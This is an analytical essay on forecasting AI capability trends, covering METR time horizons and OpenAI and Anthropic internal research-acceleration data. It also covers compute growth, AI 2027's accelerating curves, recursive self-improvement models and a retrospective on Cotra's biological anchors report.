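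The best reply starts from Lewis's concession that the ranking of models still roughly holds. A model that scores higher across many tests is probably better at what they test, whatever the size of the gap. Predicted scores also hold, because if every C is replaced with its exponential and the S-curve is adjusted to match, the formula predicts exactly the same results on every benchmark.

Forecasts over time are less secure, because a trend that is straight on one axis is curved on another. In the table, a line through the hours for years 1 and 2 gives about seven hours for year 3, whereas the index gives 28. But a forecaster can test which axis works, as Kwa and colleagues did for METR's horizons. Ho and colleagues ran a hindcast from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, because that was about the worst possible date for their method. The line still underestimated the following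 year only slightly. So a forecaster can predict scores with the axis that has predicted well, without settling what "capability" really is.

Rising test scores don't help anyone who wants to know when AI will be able to replace a researcher. Lewis points out that forecasters often extend a trend to some threshold, such as a one-month time horizon, and that their argument then depends entirely on that threshold. He thinks economic indicators are perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress, because what people will pay for a better model at least shows what it is worth to them.

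### Tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmark designers choose tasks that they can score. OpenAI has begun to publish how its coding agents do on tasks that its own research staff give them during ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, sorts the tasks by how long a person would probably need. An AI classifier then judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI drops the cases where the outcome was uncertain. A November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeeded on their own:

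| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports August to October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

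These differences make the trend harder to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Suppose a fifth of one month's tasks are monitoring and the rest are code for serving models. At October's rates, agents would succeed 36% of the time. If researchers then split their requests evenly between the two, the figure would rise to 52% without any change in the agents. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement. According to the September post, researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

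In the six months before the September post, a person also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The same post announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system may manage some well-defined tasks of that length and still fail at more than half of ordinary requests that take an afternoon.

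An agent that often fails may still be very useful if a failed attempt takes little time or money. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

### Sixteen minutes and nine minutes

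In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts the companies' data into METR's terms. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which released a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Extrapolating from index scores to METR's 80% horizon gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

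*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but says that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, drawing on a Bloomberg story, reports that some Google employees doubted whether the model's test results matched its real abilities, especially in programming.

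A factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, but some of it arises from differences in what is being compared, including the tasks. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, while a researcher at OpenAI writes a request for immediate use and may leave out much of what the agent needs. Some requests may be impossible for anyone, and the agent's tools sometimes break. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for this, so his estimate of 16 minutes is higher than the raw figure.

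The human times may differ even more. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, the gap shrinks from a factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. Naam puts the correction at up to a factor of 10, which would leave a gap of about 3. But OpenAI's September post describes the figure only as the time a human would take, without specifying how well that person knows the project. So this correction could account for most of the gap or none of it.

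Standards of success differ too. Automatic scoring like METR's can be lenient. In an earlier study, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from software projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand, they found none that a project could have accepted without changes. That model is now old, but passing a test is still different from finishing the job, and this difference makes benchmark horizons longer than real ones. OpenAI's classifier may also err, in either direction.

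Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than forecast and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, and draw METR's S-curve through the two success rates for each month:

| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
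| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 16-minute figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since these rates include no upward adjustment. The task lengths at 80% success are also far shorter than the tasks used to calculate them, so they are much less certain than those at 50%. Still, the 80% length hardly grew, as Naam says, while the 50% length doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend.

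Impossible requests may explain part of the difference. If one request in ten is impossible, the agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Correcting for that share changes the 80% lengths to 15 minutes in March and 26 in October, and cuts the doubling time from 19 months to about nine. Few of METR's tasks can be impossible, because METR takes most of its task lengths from people who finished them. Naam is right that nobody should read nine hours on an extrapolated chart as nine hours of a researcher's work. His case for slow growth is weaker, because it depends on the 80% lengths, which even a small, unknown share of impossible requests greatly affects.

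### Paid projects and a trial at Epoch

Other evidence from real work points to very fast progress. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent gets credit for a project only if evaluators judge its result at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, against about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both from September.

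The index avoids two common objections to benchmarks because its designers didn't invent the work and the standard is a professional's finished product. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves quickly only on artificial tests. But freelance work suits an outsider better than most work does. A client has to describe the project well enough for a stranger to do it, while a task inside a company often depends on things that only colleagues know. The rise is also hard to extrapolate, because two dates are too few to show a trend. Scores on an S-curve climb fastest in the middle, so the next 13 months could bring a much smaller gain in points even if the models improved just as much.

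In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI staff gave six recent models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

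GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the expected standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are roughly tied on Epoch's index, so even a forecaster who knew their index scores exactly would have predicted nearly equal results. One small organisation ran the trial, and six models are too few to estimate the index's usual error. But the trial compares the index directly with work that the organisation understands well, which very little other evidence does.

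Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. This is a reason for caution about any success rate from an AI classifier, including OpenAI's, because a classifier with the same weakness would pass work that an experienced researcher would send back.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. METR's November update supports their view, since it reports the strongest progress on checkable tasks, and Epoch's research tasks also support it.

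Other results fit less well with the idea that AI does better on work that is easy to check. Scores on freelance projects rose sixteenfold, even though those projects have no answer key. At OpenAI, agents did worst at writing code for serving models, even though engineers can run and test that code. They did much better at communication.

Lewis's objection also applies to the claim that the chasm is growing, because no scale measures both kinds of performance. Researchers could test the narrower claim that index scores, which come mostly from checkable tests, increasingly overpredict how well models do on open-ended work. They would need to repeat trials like Epoch's on several generations of models, using the same tasks and graders.

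## When investment and AI-assisted research change the trend

Most of the trend lines so far have had the date on the horizontal axis, but models improve because companies buy more chips, hire more researchers and find better training methods. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) makes this point about METR's chart of time horizons, where the release date stands in for compute, staff, data and capital, all of which have grown rapidly. A line drawn against the date fits well while these inputs grow at a steady rate, but it stops fitting if their growth slows down or speeds up.

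### What slower growth in compute would do

Training compute has doubled about every six months, a fourfold increase each year. Ho and colleagues tried to separate its effect from everything else that improves models. They write a model's capability on their index as

C = k ln F + b

F is the compute used to train the model, k is the gain from more compute, and b covers better methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since models of the same generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, so a fourfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.30 a year. Together these make 0.53, close to the overall trend of 0.55. This agreement partly follows from the method, because b is whatever compute doesn't explain.

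With these figures we can estimate what would happen if compute grew more slowly. The last column uses the same paper's formula for converting capability into time horizons:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain in capability | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 0.53 | 4.3 months |
| Twofold | 0.41 | 5.5 months |
| None | 0.30 | 7.6 months |

The bottom row is very uncertain. The three generations contain only 12 models, and Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain at constant compute between 0.1 and 0.5. The time horizon would double every 23 months at 0.1, but at 0.5 it would still double every 4.5 months, and a freeze in compute would barely change the trend.

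The table also assumes that methods would keep improving at the same speed. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the debate over how far thinking can replace experiments. If research needs both in roughly fixed proportions, extra researchers, human or artificial, achieve little without extra chips. A freeze in compute would then slow b as well, and the bottom row would be too optimistic.

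Training compute can't keep growing fourfold a year for very long. Five years of such growth would multiply it by 1,024, and even if the price of computation halved every two years, spending on a training run would have to rise about 180-fold. *METR Time Horizons* argues that AI progress comes largely from companies buying more chips and that this expansion can last only a few more years. On that view, AI becomes generally capable while the expansion lasts, the fast trend slows, or models reach the top scores on current tests without being generally capable.

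How long the investment lasts depends partly on revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, so this growth looks like a reason to expect faster progress.

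But total revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if no company's growth speeds up. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of the total and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold. The total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because Anthropic's share rises. The total can't grow more than tenfold a year unless a company's own growth speeds up, so a forecaster who extended the acceleration would eventually overestimate revenue by a wide margin.

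Some causes are missing from the data. For example, nobody has a yearly series for competition between companies and between countries, which Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* suggests was probably the biggest driver in 2025, more than technical skill.

### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Slower growth in compute would bend the trend downward, while AI that helps with AI research could bend it upward. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes companies automating their own research until capabilities grow very fast. Its original forecast includes a steepening curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last.

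Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time, S, is

S = 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + …

Multiplying every term by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term:

0.9S = 6.3 + 5.67 + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.1S = 7, so S = 70. An unlimited number of doublings fits into 70 months. Starting from the 50-minute horizon of early 2025:

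| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if every doubling takes 7 | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 hours | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.7 hours | 21 | 19 |
| 8 | 213 hours | 56 | 40 |
| 20 | about 440 working years | 140 | 61 |
| No limit | infinite | never | 70 |

The curve becomes infinite around the end of 2030. The starting horizon doesn't affect that date, so even a model that could only do one-second tasks in early 2025 would reach an infinite horizon in the same month. The date depends on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the curve would take 140 months to become infinite, and at 15% it would take 47.

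Critics objected that the data could not support this shape, and the record supports their objection. At seven months per doubling, there were about ten doublings between 2019 and early 2025. If each had taken 10% less time than the one before, and the next were due to take seven months, the first would have taken 20 months and all ten nearly 11 years, rather than the six they took. So if doubling times were shrinking at that rate, they had only just begun to, and forecasters had very few models from which to measure the change. Even after three more doublings, the curve with shrinking doubling times is only two months ahead of the curve with constant ones, which is less than the usual gap between major models.

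AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* covers how fast AI improves once it automates research. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, the forecasters say that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, because there is not enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. This is a reasonable defence of making the forecast, but it means the curve's shape came from a theory about research and not from the time series. Their single most likely year for a superhuman coder was roughly 2027, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2033 because their distributions had long tails of late dates.

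One difficulty with the theory is how short the later doublings become. In the example, the twentieth takes less than a month and the fiftieth takes just over a day. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop, from better AI to better research to the next AI, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training a new model always takes at least a few weeks, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a finite date. This hardly affects the earlier part of the curve, which could still reach month-long tasks well before the straight trend does.

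### How the forecasters have moved their dates

The AI Futures Project replaced the original forecast with the AI Futures Model, which lets users enter their own assumptions. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), written three months after the model came out, gives these changes for two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland:

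| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for the Automated Coder, before | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Median date, after | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| Current doubling time, before | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Current doubling time, after | 4 months | 4.5 months |

They shortened the doubling time because METR's revised task set showed a faster trend and because new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on it. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

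Extrapolating at a constant doubling time shows how much these two judgments matter. Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025. Reaching three working years from there takes 13.7 doublings, which would end in early 2032 at 5.5 months each. Reaching one working year takes 12.1 doublings, which would end in late 2029 at four months each. The shorter doubling time accounts for about 21 months of the difference and the lower threshold for six. Both dates are well over a year later than Kokotajlo's medians, so his forecast still depends on the trend speeding up further.

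### Finding a break in a trend

A forecaster can look for a structural break by fitting one line to the whole record, then fitting two lines that meet at some date, and comparing the errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one because they have more parameters, so the forecaster has to penalise the extra parameters or test both versions on data not used to fit them.

How soon a break shows up depends on the scatter of the points. Suppose the leading models have been gaining 0.55 a year on Ho and colleagues' index and the rate doubles to 1.1. A new leading model comes out every two months, and scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation s. The standard error of the new slope is

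s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is each model's release date in years and t̄ is the average of those dates. If s is 0.1, three models after the break give a standard error of 0.42, nearly as large as the change. Four models, which take six months, give 0.27, so the change is just over two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. With twice the scatter, reaching that threshold takes seven models and a year. These times are optimistic because they assume that the forecaster already knows the old slope, the scatter and the date of the break.

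Ho and colleagues tested their own method on simulated data. The method fits a line with one bend, estimates the date of the bend, and reports an acceleration if the slope afterwards exceeds the slope before by a set factor. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the slope within two or three months when all models sped up. But in simulations with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. If real doublings occurred in 20 periods out of 100 and the method detected 18 of them, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so most alarms would be wrong. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which then need to be checked against other evidence.

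On the real scores, the method placed the speed-up that Lewis questioned in April 2024. The new slope was 1.95 times the old one, just short of the factor of two that Ho and colleagues used as a test.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used out-of-sample tests instead. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI progress, and repeated the test each time it added another observation. Epoch's researchers decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They also checked that more frequent releases were not making progress appear faster.

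Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined mathematics score. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described all three best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

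This is stronger evidence than a bend in a single series, because the split corresponds to a known change in method. It also shows why earlier forecasts missed the change, since there was no data on reasoning models before the first ones appeared. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine exactly how fast progress had become. Like the S-curves fitted to time horizons, these curves give very different forecasts several years out.

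### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Epoch's researchers could use only public scores. METR received information about unreleased models for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of its methods, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees.

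METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The most concrete evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This interval is narrower than METR's overall range because it excludes uncertainty about whether the scores measure the right thing. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speedup.

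The estimate depends heavily on a few recent models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased ones, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier estimate, made without the newest internal models, was 1.7. thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could have argued for a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. The calculation above suggests that three or four points are about the minimum for detecting a doubling, so the case for a lasting change in slope is good but still preliminary.

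METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that the use of AI in research caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. If that estimate is right, AI added 0.72 of the extra 0.9 times the old rate, and progress without it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. Compute may still matter a great deal, since its steady growth could account for much of the old rate.

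Anthropic's employees gave far higher numbers. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed is not the company's. If half of a project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. People also misjudge their own speed. In an earlier randomised trial by METR, software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they were actually 19% slower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

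Outsiders can examine the index scores, but they have to trust METR's judgment on the causes of the speed-up and on possible bottlenecks. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed that its conclusions depended on the missing material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

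Few people had forecast a change this large. thezvi reports that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But in May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

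According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its next risk report, in August, that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. This comparison differs from METR's. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and would be 1.2 times without AI, then AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast, which is still less than double. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, after also reviewing private data, found that the August report understated the overall acceleration.

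Whether *AI 2027* now looks better or worse depends on the measure. In its spring update, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. One objection, raised in a discussion at Second Thoughts, is that the most important part of the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research. On that measure, thezvi puts METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario. Naam puts reality far behind the scenario on the length of task that AI reliably completes inside companies. METR heard that the research gains came mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone, so research can speed up while agents still fail at many ordinary requests.

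### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

A single doubling in speed would make forecast dates earlier, but would not make the trend explosive. The trend would become explosive only if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to produce a further improvement at least as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each loop is the product of its elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in the quantity before it.

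In a simplified version with one loop of strength 0.5, a 10% speed-up in research leads to better models that add another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20%. At a strength of 0.9, the total is 100%. At 1 or above, the additions never shrink, and the acceleration sustains itself. A small error in measuring the strength therefore changes the total far more near 1 than at 0.5, where it has very little effect.

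Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that feedback is currently too weak to make acceleration self-sustaining, but is getting stronger. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose. The most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better methods. An acceleration could die down for lack of data, chips or experiments, or because AI gets better at AI research without getting better at much else. METR finds none of these arguments overwhelming and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

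METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in. The elasticities are the next quantities for forecasters to measure, and Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could release. But Anthropic removed much of the detailed evidence on its own speed-up from METR's report, so anyone making a public forecast has to guess what that evidence contained.

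### Charts that attract investment

METR's chart may affect the trend it records, whereas a forecast of solar prices in a research paper probably has little effect on the price of panels. The Indian Express reports that Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing or speeding up, and that AI companies compete for higher time horizons. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, partly in the hope of keeping the trend going. Moore's law is the obvious precedent. It helped drive the boom in personal computing and held for more than 50 years.

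If a trend continues partly because people believe in it, its past success is weaker evidence for its future than it seems. The trend could have held because the technology had a natural rate of progress, or because investors kept providing enough funding to sustain it. Both would produce the same points on the chart, but a trend that depends on investors can end suddenly. Suppose a few disappointing models persuade investors to cut the growth of training compute from fourfold to twofold a year. By the earlier estimate, the time horizon would then double every 5.5 months instead of every 4.3, and the slower progress would seem to justify the cut.

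Competition over a measure can also change what it measures. If companies train their models to do well on tasks like METR's, time horizons can rise faster than ability on other work, and a conversion between the two that was accurate for older models would no longer be accurate.

People can also respond to a forecast in ways that make it wrong. In September 2026, while METR's staff were still at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. If the companies acted on it, a forecast of rapid progress could turn out wrong partly because the people who control the inputs had taken it seriously. A forecaster can allow for this by making the forecast conditional, for example by predicting a doubling every four months if compute keeps growing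 fourfold a year. To put a date on transformative AI, the forecaster would then also have to predict what the companies, their investors and governments will decide.

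## The forecast that compared computing power with the brain

A trend in compute cannot be used to date transformative AI without an assumption about how much compute is enough. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that amount from biology. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) extended three trends with long records (hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of training methods) until they reached this threshold, which no data could supply.

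Earlier forecasters had also compared computers with brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec projected in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that strong AI would arrive around 2010, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar comparisons to arrive at 2029. According to one explanation in *Bio Anchors*, a page of excerpts from Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the debate, Moravec's date was too early because he ignored training. He estimated the computation needed to run a mind, but developers first have to train one, which takes far more computation than running it for a moment.

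### Six guesses at the threshold

Cotra's question was when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. She measured training in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took roughly 10²³. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) sets out her six "biological anchors", each a different guess at what a transformative model would need with 2020 methods:

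| Anchor | Training requires | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About what a brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
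| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

The three "horizon" anchors have 65% of the total weight. For these, Cotra estimated how much the brain computes per second and multiplied that by the number of seconds of experience the model would need. That number depended partly on a scaling law, since larger networks need more data, and partly on the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This takes very little experience for predicting the next word, but for learning to run research projects it might take a whole project. Cotra called this length her largest source of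 uncertainty.

The evolution anchor is even rougher, because it assumes that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as fast as a nematode worm. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because its threshold is so low that there would have been a substantial chance that AlphaStar, an existing AI that played a video game, was already large enough to be transformative.

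### From a threshold to a date

Cotra then forecast how much computation a developer could afford. Epoch AI and Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, give her assumptions:

1. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by a factor of about a million.
2. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. She based the limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
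3. Better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

A simplified version shows how these combine. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so at her rate it would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, and $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. If methods double in efficiency every 2.5 years, five years of progress makes that worth 1.6 × 10²⁷ in 2020 terms. After 2025, the number of doublings per year is

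1/2.5 + 1/2 + 1/2.5 = 1.3

so the effective amount grows by a factor of 2^1.3, or 2.46, each year. The medium-horizon threshold is about 19 million times the 2025 amount, which is 24.2 doublings or 18.6 years, and a developer could afford it in 2043.

Now suppose the threshold is wrong by a factor of 1,000. That is almost exactly ten doublings, so the date moves by 10/1.3, or 7.7 years. The last column repeats the calculation with the faster growth of 10.7-fold a year that Scott Alexander reports for the period since Cotra wrote:

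| Threshold (FLOP) | Years after 2025, at 2.46-fold a year | Years after 2025, at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10³¹ | 10.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 × 10³⁴ | 18.6 | 7.1 |
| 3 × 10³⁷ | 26.3 | 10.0 |

A thousandfold error in the threshold shifts the forecast date by less than eight years, because the date depends on the logarithm of the threshold. This is the main reason such a forecast is possible. But the shift stays this small only while the trends continue. Once spending reaches 1% of GDP, it can grow only about as fast as the economy. If the economy grows 3% a year, the effective amount of computing power would grow 1.8-fold a year, and the same error would shift the date by nearly 12 years.

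The full model uses a probability distribution for the threshold and includes the limits on each trend. It gives an 8% chance that the computation becomes affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She did not think transformative AI would necessarily arrive as soon as someone could pay for the computation. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model overestimated the probability for early dates, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated it for late ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

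### How the trends turned out

Training compute has a long record, but early attempts to fit a trend to it went wrong. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling in less than four months. Hadshar notes that later analysis with more data found it was doubling about every six months. Over five years, compute grows 100,000-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months, but 1,000-fold if it doubles every six months. Epoch AI found evidence that the faster trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published it. According to John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update*, the slower trend still held in early 2025, mostly because spending kept rising.

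Cotra assumed that computing speed per dollar would double about every 2.5 years, and *Trends in GPU price-performance* found about the same rate across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. But her starting level was almost ten times too low, because she had used an older chip, rental prices that large companies could beat, and too low an estimate of how fully developers use their chips. By the simplified calculation, that error made her forecast about two and a half years too late.

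Spending grew faster than she expected. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of training runs rose about threefold a year from 2009 to mid-2022. Crox puts more recent growth at 2.5-fold a year, which means spending doubled every nine months rather than every two years, as she had forecast. Her forecast of the amount spent was closer than her forecast of its growth. She predicted $1 billion, and in a comment on the post, Crox cites an Epoch estimate of $400 million for training GPT-4.5, released in 2025.

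Cotra's largest error was in estimating how quickly training methods would become more efficient. Her main source had measured the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 researchers needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower improvement in her forecast because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not yet at the ability to transform the world. The adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the halving time for language models, all between six and eight months. Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), explains that efficiency improves slowly on old, easy tasks like AlexNet's and much faster on tasks at the frontier.

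Alexander calculates that effective compute, which counts both hardware and methods, grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra's inputs implied 3.6-fold. That 3.6 is higher than the 2.46 in the example, perhaps because she expected spending to rise especially fast before 2025. Correcting only the growth in the efficiency of methods, to threefold a year, would bring the example's medium-horizon date forward from 2043 to 2034. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on the efficiency of methods than on any of the model's other three main components.

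Efficiency gains may depend on growth in compute, although the model treats the two as independent. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* describes experiments in which most of the measured gains came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. Slower growth in compute could therefore slow efficiency gains too, even if researchers had enough chips for their experiments.

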